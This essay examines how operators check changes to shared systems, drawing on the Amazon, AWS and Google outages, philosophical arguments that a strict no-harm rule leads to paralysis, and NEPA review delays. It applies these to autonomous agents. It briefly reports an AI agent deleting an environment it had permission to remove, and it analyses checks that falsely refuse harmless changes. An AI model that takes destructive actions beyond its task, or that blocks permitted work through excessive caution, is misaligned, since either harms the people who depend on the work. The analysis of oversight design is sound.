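### Stricter review at Amazon's online store

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. NDTV, citing a *Business Insider* report on internal documents, says Amazon lost 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March. The change that caused the second outage went live after somebody bypassed the formal documentation and approval process.

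A briefing note quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) listed new uses of generative AI among the contributing factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had drawn inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

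But the internal documents describe a 90-day "code safety reset" that slowed changes to about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. During the reset, two people had to review each code change. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and Amazon's statement that it is inaccurate to say that every AI-assisted change needs senior approval. The review rule is compatible with that statement if it applied to all code, however engineers had produced it.

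### Wide reach and failing safeguards

The outdated wiki and the stale check at AWS both led to actions based on information that was no longer correct. Another common cause was that a single mistake could have wide effects. Google copied the blank policy worldwide, AWS used a single DNS plan for a region, and Kiro had permission to delete an entire environment. Amazon likewise blamed its March incident on systems that let one team's error spread too far. Limiting a change's reach does not require predicting who will be harmed, so it is useful even when the list of affected parties is incomplete.

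Adding safeguards can also create new ways to fail. Hochstein conjectures that once a system is reliable enough, most major incidents involve either an attempt to fix a smaller problem or a component meant to improve reliability. The AWS outage fits this conjecture well. AWS ran three Enactors so that one could fail safely, but two of them interfered with each other. The health checks then removed healthy machines. Hochstein thought Google's report contained too little information to judge whether its outage also fits.

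A later outage affected payroll offices at companies that use Workday's software for payroll and timekeeping. Workday's disaster-recovery site, which is meant to take over after a failure, unexpectedly wrote to the live databases and left their data inconsistent. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists this outage among nine that occurred between 12 and 17 November.

### What the operators stopped

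After each failure, the operator restricted some kind of change:

| Operator | What it stopped or slowed | Where | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2025 | All changes to Service Control, and policy changes that staff push manually | One system | Until Google had fully repaired it |
| AWS, October 2025 | The DNS Planner and Enactors | DynamoDB, worldwide | Until AWS had fixed the fault and added protections |
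| AWS, after December 2025 | Access to live systems, which now needs peer review | AWS | No end date given |
| Amazon's store, March 2026 | Code changes, which needed two reviewers | About 335 systems | 90 days |

Google and AWS came close to paralysis within a small part of their systems. Their freezes, which were meant to be temporary, blocked harmless changes along with harmful ones. Amazon's store continued to change its code under stricter review. None of the companies published how many changes were delayed. AWS had described frequent DNS updates as crucial for adding capacity and handling hardware failures, so somebody presumably had to make urgent updates another way while the automation was off.

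Human review becomes a bottleneck if AI tools increase the number of changes. NDTV reports that Amazon's engineers were producing more code with AI and that this was causing problems in the review process. If two reviewers each spend half an hour on a change, 1,000 changes a week take 1,000 hours to review, which is full-time work for about 25 people. Twice as many changes would require about 50 people.

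Waiting can also be dangerous when a change fixes a security flaw. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that IT teams were rushing to fix flaws that AI had found, and that some of the fixes caused failures. One fix slowed the classified internal network of the US National Security Agency in November 2026. A longer test might have prevented that, but it would have given attackers more time to use the flaw. Bank executives and the agency told Congress that security fixes caused the recent outages. However, Hochstein found explicit reports of this for only one of his nine cases, the one at the agency.

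Large operators are still pursuing automation. Microsoft had an outage in November 2026 that left many business customers without email for about a day. *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages while they struggled to find the cause, and that Microsoft now plans to use more AI agents to help diagnose failures. A year after the Kiro interruption at AWS, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the company was allowing agents to act autonomously.

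### What incident reports leave out

A single incident is enough to prove that a check is unsound, but it doesn't show how often the check fails. Calculating that requires the number of changes that went well, which operators rarely publish. One disaster would be a rate of one in a million if AWS's Enactors had applied a million plans before October 2025, but one in 10,000 if they had applied only 10,000. The Azure study of staged rollouts was more informative because it counted harmless rollouts as well as faulty ones.

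Many failures also go unexplained. Hochstein could find no details of what had gone wrong in three of the nine outages on his list, those at Anthropic, United Airlines and Marriott. For a fourth, at JPMorgan Chase, he found only a mention of a software bug. Microsoft made its full report available only to customers.

Published accounts can be incomplete or change later. The day after its outage, Google (2025) blamed "an invalid automated quota update". The full report, which followed within a day, mentions only a "policy change" and does not make clear whether a person or a program made it. The June failure is therefore good evidence about changes that combine, but uncertain evidence about changes made by autonomous systems. Hochstein welcomed the speed of the report but thought there were hard limits on what investigators can learn so quickly.

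The Kiro case is harder to judge because Amazon sells the agent it was defending, and the newspaper relied on unnamed employees. Incident databases can make such disputed claims look like facts, and a count of their entries is partly a count of news stories. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a register of AI incidents, attributes the retail outages to AI-assisted code and lists AWS among the affected systems, although Amazon denies both claims.

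False refusals are even less visible. If a reviewer at Amazon rejects a harmless improvement to the checkout page, there is no outage and nobody writes an incident report, even if Amazon loses orders by keeping the old page.

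## Philosophical arguments that a strict duty not to harm forbids action

A reviewer who may approve only changes that will harm nobody has to refuse almost every change. Suppose a change to a shared system carries an independent 0.1% risk of harm to each of 1,000 parties. The chance that it harms at least one of them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To bring that down to 5%, engineers would have to cut each party's risk to about 1 in 20,000, or to about 1 in 20 million if there were a million parties.

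If the 1,000 parties all depend on one link and fail together, the change has only a 0.1% chance of harming anybody, but if it does, it harms all 1,000. The expected number of victims is one, the same as when the parties fail independently. A reviewer who looks only at the chance of harming somebody would prefer the change that might harm everyone at once.

The same problem arises in ordinary life, because nearly everything people do puts others at some small risk. Several philosophers have argued that a strict duty not to harm would therefore forbid people from acting at all.

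### A right not to be exposed to risk

If people have a right that others not kill them, they might also have a right that others do nothing that could kill them. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that this would make human society impossible, since nobody could drive a car in a town where other people live. Requiring consent doesn't help, because a driver's neighbours could veto the driving, and the driver could veto their coal fires, which pollute the air. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". On the storage link, payroll could veto agent A's backups and A's owner could veto payroll's transfers, because each slows the other down.

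An obvious fix is to ignore risks below some limit. Hansson cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection that a tradition that treats stealing even a penny as a violation of rights offers no basis for choosing the smallest risk that counts. Engineers can accept a limit set by convention, but it still has to give sensible results.

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, describes a man who can dump a toxic chemical in a pond or a river. He shares the pond with one neighbour, who would face a 1 in 1,000 risk of harm. The river would expose a million people downstream to a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 each. A limit of 1 in 500,000 on the risk to each person forbids using the pond but permits using the river, even though using the river has a 63% chance of harming somebody. A check that applies a limit to each user separately would likewise favour policy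 changes that spread their risk widely.

In another case, somebody plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger with a revolver picked at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet. The chance of death is below the limit on acceptable risk, but no amount of enjoyment for the player could justify it. Making toast also carries a tiny risk of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, yet nobody objects to it.

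Smith argues that the stranger's death would be a normal result of the game, whereas a fatal toaster fire would need further explanation, such as faulty wiring. He proposes that people have a right against risks whose outcome would need little or no special explanation. Spreading such a risk over many people would still violate this right, because if it would be normal for somebody downstream to be harmed, it would be normal for some particular person to be harmed.

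This proposal would stop a policy update that deletes the files of one randomly chosen user in a million, but allow one that loses files only if two disks happen to fail during the installation. Both verdicts seem right, but the proposal offers little protection against combined failures. For example, Google's new quota code crashed only when a policy with blank fields arrived two weeks later. Because the crash depended on that further cause, the code would probably have counted as low risk.

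A limit is also hard to enforce if nobody can measure the risk. Hansson points out that studies of disease reliably detect only increases of about a tenth or more. If 10% of people already die of heart disease, a substance that kills one more person in every 100 may go unnoticed. The usual proposals for an acceptable risk of death are far lower, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Similarly, if payroll is already late on 10% of days for unrelated reasons, an operator will struggle to see that a change has raised this to 11%.

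### The paralysis argument

Many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. They also believe that it takes more than an equal benefit to someone else to justify a harm. A driver hurrying to save five people from the tide may not run over one person who is blocking the path. Such views are *non-consequentialist*, meaning that they judge an act by more than its results. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, try to show that they lead to an absurd conclusion:

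1. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm, and stronger than reasons for providing an equal benefit.
2. Ordinary acts have enormous effects that nobody can foresee. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. That child will cause some accidents, prevent others, and affect who is born in later generations.
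3. Nobody has more reason to expect good effects than bad ones.
4. Since harms count for more, the unforeseeable effects weigh against driving. Someone who stays at home merely allows whatever happens, so the extra weight doesn't apply.
5. The unforeseeable effects far exceed the foreseeable ones, so the benefit of buying milk can't tip the balance. People should therefore do as little as possible.

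"The Paralysis Argument" compares daily life to a box containing a pair of magic dice. Anyone who shakes the box gets a dollar, and the roll either saves a life or kills someone, with no reason to expect one more than the other. On standard non-consequentialist views, nobody should shake it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a death one causes counts as −2 and a death one prevents counts as +1. A drive to get milk that eventually causes 500 deaths and prevents 500 scores −500, and the value of the milk adds almost nothing. If the person stays at home, the deaths and rescues count equally and cancel out, so the score is zero.

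MacAskill and Mogensen offer the conclusion as a reason to revise the first premise or to accept a very demanding morality, not as a recommendation to stay at home. Under the demanding morality, people may act to improve the far future, for instance by making human extinction less likely, because the good they aim at is then also long-term. But it permits little else, so a person's whole life would have to serve that goal.

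A check on policy changes can have the same problem without considering the far future. Suppose each of 1,000 users is equally likely to gain or lose one minute from a change. The expected benefit and expected harm are both 500 minutes. A rule like the one Richens and colleagues suggest subtracts an extra penalty for harm, so the change scores below zero. If each user could instead gain or lose ten minutes, the penalty would be ten times as large, although the average effect would still be zero. The check will therefore reject more changes simply because their effects are less certain.

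### Effects nobody can foresee

One reply to the paralysis argument is that people needn't consider effects they can't foresee. The philosopher James Lenman takes roughly this view, but MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that anyone can say which effects count as foreseeable. If an effect counted only when the agent could be sure of it, reckless driving would be acceptable. If it counted only above a fixed probability, pressing a button with a chance just below that threshold of killing a million people would be as acceptable as pressing one with the same chance of killing one person. The threshold therefore has to fall as the possible harm grows, which amounts to weighing harms by their probability, as the paralysis argument does from the start.

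In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes an act's actual effects from its expected effects. The unforeseeable effects of helping an old lady across the road are unlikely to actually cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each making the world one unit better or worse, the total will typically be around 100 units better or worse. But there's no reason to think that helping her is more likely to lead to a distant disaster than to prevent one. These possibilities therefore cancel in expectation, and the choice depends on the foreseeable effects.

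This relies on the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle because its results depend on how one divides the possibilities. The chance that an unknown book is red is one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but much lower if every colour is a separate option. Greaves finds the principle far less problematic when the possibilities mirror each other, as they do for the old lady. She thinks a real difficulty remains in *complex* cases, where there are reasons to expect effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

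Even if Greaves is right, her answer works only for people who weigh harms and benefits equally. If a harm counts −2 and a benefit +1, equal chances of each don't cancel out.

For a check on a shared system, her distinction suggests leaving out effects for which there is no evidence either way and investigating those with a known cause. That removes some false refusals, but many changes will be complex cases. For example, moving backups to the night should help daytime users but may interfere with other companies' overnight maintenance, and the check can't assume that these effects cancel out.

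### When precaution forbids everything

The *precautionary principle* is the rule that people should avoid steps that create a risk of harm until clear evidence shows those steps are safe. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts weak versions of it, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which governments may not use scientific uncertainty to justify postponing cost-effective protection. He criticizes the strong version, which requires strict controls whenever harm is possible, even if the evidence is speculative and the controls are expensive.

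Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. If regulators demand long tests of new medicines, they protect patients from bad drugs but keep good ones from people who need them. If they ban nuclear power, they may increase the use of coal. Applied consistently, the principle is paralysing, "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all."

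Sunstein gives figures for a proposal to lower the American limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. In the worst case, keeping the old limit would cause over 100 deaths a year. The new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. But spending on regulation can also cause deaths, because it leaves people poorer and poorer people are less healthy. Estimates range from one death for every $7 million to one for every $50 million, so spending $200 million might cause between 4 and 29 deaths. Sunstein doesn't endorse any of these estimates, but he argues that anyone applying a principle triggered by speculative evidence of harm would have to take them seriously too.

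He thinks the principle seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice a new loss more readily than a benefit they never received. A form for reviewing policy changes would encourage the same mistake if it had a space for the risks of making the change but none for the risks of not making it.

Defenders of the precautionary principle can answer that officials tend to neglect slow or unlikely dangers, and that the principle corrects this. Sunstein agrees that it sometimes does. But officials may just as easily neglect the people who would gain from an activity, such as the poor who might benefit from cheaper genetically modified food.

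### When refusing a change does harm

The paralysis argument favours staying still because stillness usually counts as allowing harm rather than doing it. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss an exception in which an earthquake throws you on top of another person, who will suffocate unless you move. If you stay where you are, you kill her. They contrast this with a case in which Henry lies still in a sealed room until electric dust settles and closes a circuit, setting off an explosion that kills Bill. Many people would say that Henry only lets Bill die.

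An idle monitor that fails to stop an overload is like Henry. A backup program that already sends 20 units of traffic is closer to the person lying on someone's chest. If its schedule stays the same, it keeps sending the traffic, and any resulting delay to payroll is harm it does rather than allows. The usual preference for allowing harm over doing it therefore gives little support to keeping a policy merely because it is already in force.

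Suppose the present policy carries a 2% risk of harm to each of 1,000 users and a replacement carries a 0.1% risk. The expected number of victims is 20 without the change and one with it. A rule against risking any harm forbids both options, leaving the reviewer no permitted choice. A reviewer who compares the two would approve the replacement, even if they counted harm from changes as ten times worse than harm from refusals, since ten is still less than 20. Comparing the options therefore permits action unless the extra weight on harm from changes is too large.

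The change is harder to justify if it puts different people at risk. If the replacement lowers every user's risk, nobody has grounds to object beforehand. But if it protects those users by moving the danger to an outsider, the case resembles running over one person to save five, which most people think is wrong. Counting the victims of inaction still leaves a moral conflict, and the reviewer needs a rule for weighing one person's loss against another's gain.

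### Two tests for winners and losers

Economists use two such rules. A change passes the *Pareto test* if it leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. It passes the *Kaldor-Hicks test* if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. The table gives invented gains and losses in dollars for four changes to the backup program:

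| Change | Backup owner | Payroll | Pareto test | Kaldor-Hicks test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the files before sending them | +10 | 0 | Pass | Pass |
| Send them during payroll's busiest hour | +10 | −4 | Fail | Pass |
| Send them in that hour and pay payroll $5 | +5 | +1 | Pass | Pass |
| Send extra copies in that hour | +3 | −4 | Fail | Fail |

The Pareto test protects payroll but gives every affected party a veto. If each of 1,000 parties has an independent 1% chance of losing anything, a change has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing. The test also favours whichever policy came first. If the backups already run during payroll's busiest hour, moving them would make their owner worse off, so the test would block the move even though it would help payroll.

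The Kaldor-Hicks test permits far more changes, including ones that make the same people lose every time. Hansson describes a polluting factory whose economic benefits to a whole country outweigh the total health risk, although its neighbours bear all of that risk and get only a small share of the benefits. In his more extreme example, a manager facing a gas leak can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% risk of death each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and ten if he doesn't. Hansson argues that a rational manager may still refuse to send him, because imposing so high a risk on one person would be unfair.

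Under a less strict Pareto test, a change passes if nobody can expect beforehand to lose from it, even if somebody does lose afterwards. The trip to the supermarket passes this test. MacAskill and Mogensen reject the test as an answer to their argument. They imagine a town that buys an ambulance whose AI will run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. Everyone is equally likely to need the ambulance or to be in its way, so everyone's chances of survival improve, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the town to use it. Their verdict is an intuition, and some towns might reasonably vote for the ambulance. But the example shows that an automated policy can pass the test even if it is designed to kill somebody in certain situations.

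### Fair exchange and compensation

The Pareto test in expectation is easier to defend if the same people take turns bearing the risks and enjoying the benefits. Under one proposal, people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it when the exposure is part of a fair system that benefits the exposed person. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but most of them gain more from being able to drive than they lose from the danger.

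Suppose 30 users of the storage link each make ten changes a year. Each change is worth $20 to the user who makes it and has a 0.01% chance of causing each other user a delay that costs $1,000. A user gains $200 a year and loses an expected $29 from the 290 changes that others make, so all 30 can expect to come out ahead without having to approve each change. But if payroll also depends on the link and makes no changes, it loses an expected $30 a year and gains nothing. This arrangement is fair to payroll only if payroll benefits in some other way or receives compensation.

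Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, examines what is owed to people put at risk by an activity they take no part in. Contractualism holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In his example, ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance over a lifetime of being severely injured by falling debris, so about ten will be injured. Some contractualists judge the risk beforehand, when each person's expected loss is tiny, and permit air travel. Others judge it from the position of someone who has been injured. That person's loss is greater than any passenger's loss from not flying, so these contractualists forbid air travel unless the victims receive enough compensation.

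Nozick defines full compensation as leaving a person no worse off than if the harmful act had never happened. If that takes $500,000 per victim, an airline could pay each victim that sum, or it could pay all ten million people 50 cents in advance and give the victims nothing more. Either plan has an expected cost of $5 million and is worth 50 cents to each person beforehand. Endörfer argues that people who judge risks only beforehand have no reason to prefer the first plan, and that it would be callous to tell a man who has lost an arm that he has already had his 50 cents.

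Paying victims afterwards would let agents make many changes that a strict veto would block, provided somebody sets the money aside. Compensation works best for losses that money can repair, such as overdraft fees after a late salary, and it does not work for deaths.

Compensation also requires identifying the victims. In Hansson's example, a chemical raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1.0% to 1.5%. About 15 of them fall ill, but nobody can tell which five would have stayed healthy without the chemical. A fund could pay each patient a third of the full amount, but the five harmed by the chemical would receive too little. A similar problem would arise if payroll were late 15 times a year and ten of those delays would have happened anyway.

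### Stopping to ask a person

Participants in online AI safety discussions have proposed a simpler default. If an agent's task conflicts with its instruction to avoid side effects, the agent reports the conflict to a human supervisor and waits instead of acting. The supervisor can reject the action or make the side effect an explicit part of the task. This differs from the penalised agents in gridworlds that stopped acting, because the supervisor can overrule the refusal.

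One participant objected that almost every decision involves some conflict, if only because doing one thing means not doing another, so the agent would refer nearly everything to its supervisor. The supervisor would then face the same backlog as reviewers who check every change by hand.

The person who made the proposal then suggested that the agent could ask fewer questions by learning to predict the supervisor's answers and acting alone when confident enough. The other participant doubted that anyone could set a sensible confidence threshold. When an agent has many reasonable options, it may give each a low probability even though all are acceptable.

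Waiting is a safe default if the present situation is stable and tolerable, and the supervisor understands the question and can answer before the situation changes. A backup program that needs approval to switch from nightly to hourly copies can wait until Monday without harming anyone. Waiting is unsafe when harm grows in the meantime. If the storage link has a load of 110 and agent A requests permission to withdraw its 20 units, a 30-minute wait adds 300 gigabytes to the queue, which then takes another 30 minutes to clear. Stopping halfway can also be worse than finishing or never starting, for example if an agent has deleted the old access rules but not yet installed the new ones.

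Designers can reduce these dangers by choosing a safe fallback in advance for each situation. On the overloaded link, agent A could cut its traffic to a guaranteed share and then request permission to send more. During a change of access rules, it could keep the old rules until the new ones are ready.

The supervisor may also be the wrong person to ask. If agent A's owner benefits from the extra traffic and has never heard of the payroll office, the owner's approval does not protect that office. Asking everyone who depends on the link would protect payroll better, but it would bring back the vetoes that Hansson warned about.

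## What environmental review shows about checking before acting

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which dates from 1970, makes federal agencies examine how their plans affect other people without giving those people a veto. Before an agency permits a railway or leases land for drilling, it must study the likely environmental effects and publish its findings. Unlike the strong precautionary principle, NEPA lets an agency approve a project that it expects to cause serious damage, so it is not a sound check. The main drawback for harmless projects is delay, which the government has measured for years.

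For most of NEPA's history, regulations required agencies to consider indirect and cumulative effects as well as direct ones. *Indirect effects* come later or farther away, such as oil wells that become profitable because a new railway can carry their oil. *Cumulative effects* build up from several projects, as when ten farms each take a harmless amount of water from a river and together run it dry. The payroll delay that Agents A and B caused was also a cumulative effect.

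### Three levels of review

Agencies must look more closely at actions they expect to do more harm. The triggers below follow the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress. The times come from *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA.

| Level | When it applies | Time to complete |
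|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The action belongs to a class that normally has no significant effect | No government-wide figures |
| Environmental assessment | The agency expects no significant effect, or does not know | 9.6 months on average at the Department of Transportation, for assessments begun and finished in 2021–23 |
| Environmental impact statement | The agency can reasonably foresee a significant effect | Median of 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024 |

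Only about 1% of environmental reviews across the federal government are full environmental impact statements. This estimate is rough because it relies partly on a 2011 count of economic stimulus projects. At the Department of Transportation, categorical exclusions make up more than 99% of reviews.

The council studied 1,903 full statements from 2010 to 2024. Agencies finished 118 within a year, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years, and such long cases raise the mean above the median. For 2010–18, the median time from the first public notice to the final decision was 3.5 years and the mean was 4.5. For 2021–24, the median was 2.5 years and the mean was 3.8. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a think tank, says the average statement is more than 1,000 pages long.

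These times include periods when an agency or a developer paused work, so they overstate how long the analysis itself takes. But the council left out statements that agencies withdrew or cancelled. If a developer gave up on a harmless project because the review took too long, that false refusal does not appear in the data.

### Paralysis or ordinary delay

House Speaker Mike Johnson blamed "a broken federal permitting system" in *House Passes Historic Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026). ACORE, which represents renewable energy companies, argues that agencies lengthen their reviews to "litigation-proof" them.

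Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) collects figures on NEPA lawsuits. Resources for the Future, a research institute, found that opponents challenged nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects that completed full environmental impact statements. Challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 for the others. The Breakthrough Institute examined 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but the lawsuits delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average.

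Many projects therefore waited years even though the courts sided with the agency. These delays were not necessarily false refusals, because the courts decide whether the agency studied the effects properly, not whether the project will do harm. Lawsuits may explain only part of the 15-month gap, since people are more likely to sue over large and controversial projects, which might have been slow anyway.

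Other researchers blame delays on staff shortages, uncertain funding and other permits. The Center for Progressive Reform concludes that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay, and notes that by some estimates up to 98% of decisions avoid a full statement. The council's data partly support this view. Agencies generally had to wait only 30 days between a final statement and a decision, but the median wait was 2.8 months, so something other than the required wait was delaying decisions.

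The two sides are partly counting different things. If 1,000 actions include 990 routine repairs and ten power lines, a check that delays only the power lines leaves 99% of actions unaffected, but it may delay most of what people are waiting for. None of these figures measures the harm that reviews prevented, so they cannot show whether the delays were worthwhile.

### How far to follow the effects

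Indirect effects have no natural end. For example, a railway encourages drilling, the oil goes to refineries, and people burn the fuel in cars. On 29 May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court decided how much of such a chain an agency must study.

The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, approved an 88-mile line in north-eastern Utah. Environmental groups and a Colorado county challenged the approval, and a lower court cancelled the approval because the board had not fully studied the oil drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed the lower court 8 to 0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. It held that an agency does not have to consider the effects of projects that are separate in time or place from the one it is reviewing.

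The Court also told judges to accept an agency's choices about the scope and detail of a review if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness" (quoted in Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA*). This gives agencies less reason to write thousand-page reviews to protect themselves in court. According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, the ruling reaffirmed a 2004 decision that an agency need not analyse effects it has no authority to prevent. Three justices relied on that limit in a separate opinion.

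The decision departs from the counterfactual definition of harm. If some wells would not exist without the railway, the simple counterfactual formula counts their damage as harm done by the railway. The Court let the board leave that damage out of its review. This makes reviews shorter and more predictable, but it will let some harmful projects through unless whoever approves the wells and refineries examines them properly.

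Separation in time and place is a usable limit on what a check of a shared computer system must consider, but it can miss harmful combinations of changes. Agents A and B add traffic to the same link at the same time, so a check could follow the Court's rule and still count both changes. The blank policy that triggered Google's faulty quota code came two weeks after the code, so a check of the code might have ignored the policy as a separate change.

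A limit based on authority is riskier here because Agent A cannot prevent B's change and B cannot prevent A's. Each could therefore ignore the other's change, and payroll would be late. An agent can safely stop tracing effects at the edge of its authority only if someone else, such as the link's operator, has authority over the combined changes and checks them.

### Pressure to loosen the rules

Officials and lawmakers loosened NEPA repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations that had applied to all agencies and left each agency to revise its own procedures. In July 2025 Congress let developers pay 125% of a review's cost to get a faster one, with an assessment finished within 180 days or a full statement within a year. *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules* (Guillén, 2026) reported that the Environmental Protection Agency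 proposed what it called "minor changes" to its own procedures in June 2026.

A much larger change followed on 3 December 2026, when President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Joule Post lists its main effects on lawsuits. Opponents have 150 days to sue instead of up to six years, and only people who raised the issue during public comment may sue. A court that finds a review flawed can only send it back to the agency, and the project may proceed in the meantime.

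In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a critical memo on the bill, Bookbinder (2026) thinks the shorter deadline matters less than it seems, because people who took part in a review can decide within 150 days whether to sue. The comment rule could do more damage to people who learn of a harm late. If a similar rule applied to shared computer systems, a payroll office that lost access to an archive in June but didn't discover this until January would have no right to complain.

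In *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a letter to the House, Camacho, Glicksman and other legal scholars (2026) object that developers could build projects even after a court had found a violation. A review could then reveal a problem that nobody could act on until the project was finished. The scholars also argue that earlier reforms were already working, since the median time for a full environmental impact statement had fallen by 28% between 2020 and 2024.

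The Supreme Court allowed agencies to leave out separate projects when tracing effects. The bill as introduced also went further here, directing agencies to leave out both separate projects and speculative effects, according to *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review* (Waters, 2026). A similar rule for the storage link could forbid A's check from counting B's pending traffic, even if A's owner wanted to count it.

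People waiting for a permit know how the check burdens them, while those it protects may never learn they were in danger. This probably helps explain why the Act had such broad support. Geman (2026), in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, reports that renewable energy developers, manufacturers, the oil and gas industry and many unions backed it, although many environmental advocates and several tribal groups opposed it. A visible disaster creates pressure for stricter checks, as when Amazon's store added a second reviewer after its outages. Neither kind of pressure is good evidence of how strict a check should be.

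### Harm to others and the cost of deciding

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock offered a way to think about how strict a check should be by asking how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts. If one person can decide for everybody, decisions are quick but may seriously harm the others. Each additional required approval makes such harm less likely, but agreement takes more time and bargaining. The time and bargaining needed rise steeply near unanimity, because anyone can hold out for a better deal.

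Let *k* be the number of people who must approve, *H*(*k*) the expected harm to those who did not agree, and *D*(*k*) the cost of deciding. The best rule is the *k* that makes *H*(*k*) + *D*(*k*) as small as possible. With invented figures in dollars per change, a storage link with ten users might look like this:

| Users who must approve | Expected harm to others | Cost of deciding | Total | Total if deciding costs a tenth as much |
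|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 102 | 100.2 |
| 3 | 55 | 8 | 63 | 55.8 |
| 5 | 30 | 18 | **48** | 31.8 |
| 7 | 15 | 35 | 50 | 18.5 |
| 9 | 4 | 80 | 84 | **12** |
| 10 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 20 |

Requiring five approvals is the best of these rules. Going from three to five prevents another $25 of harm and adds $10 to the cost of deciding, while going from five to seven prevents another $15 of harm and adds $17. Unanimity, like the vetoes in Hansson's society of stalemates, prevents all the harm but is the most expensive rule.

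The best number of approvals depends on how much harm a change can do and how much each decision costs. If a class of changes does only a tenth as much harm, one approval is enough, with a total cost of $12 compared with $13.50 for three. NEPA similarly requires the most expensive of its three levels of review only where the agency expects significant effects. If deciding costs a tenth as much, as in the last column, nine approvals are best.

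Adding the two costs together does not show who bears each one. Buchanan and Tullock imagined someone choosing a rule before knowing which side of later decisions he would be on, so he might bear either cost. Whoever runs payroll already knows they will never propose a change to the link, so they have little to gain from quick decisions and would choose unanimity. The owner of the backup program would prefer a much looser rule, and under the five-approval rule could get approvals from five users who lose nothing when payroll is late. Using the model also requires an estimate of the harm each rule prevents, which the official figures on NEPA do not provide.

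### Applying this to automated decisions

Sorting actions by risk, as environmental review does, also works well for autonomous agents' policy changes. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes a day and a thorough check takes an hour. Checking them all takes 1,000 hours, but if only one in a hundred needs a thorough check, the work takes ten. The other 990 changes could still cause harm together. If each adds only 0.1 units of traffic to the storage link, they add 99 units in total, more than three times the spare capacity. An automatic exclusion therefore needs a running total as well as a limit on each change. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) notes that the bill as introduced let agencies apply two or more categorical exclusions to a single action, with some exceptions for overlapping size limits. Combining exclusions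 this way could also hide cumulative effects.

Operators will also have to limit how far they trace effects, and they will face pressure to loosen any check that delays work. They can prepare for that pressure by recording the harms a check prevents alongside the delays it causes. Unlike a refused railway, a refused policy change can be tried on an isolated copy of the system. Because automated systems make many similar changes, an operator could test a random sample of the low-risk changes that were refused and count how many would have done no harm.

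Speed is the largest difference between environmental review and checks on an autonomous system. A 2.2-year review or a lawsuit is too slow for a backup schedule that changes every night. A payroll office affected by such a change may have no independent body to appeal to before its deadline, so rules and limits already in force when the change is made have to provide the protection that courts gave people who challenged projects under NEPA.

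Each review also costs far less, since a computer can repeat a check thousands of times for less than the price of one impact statement. This makes stricter rules worthwhile, for the reason given in the last column of the table. But someone still has to find out who depends on what, and automation may not make that ten times cheaper.

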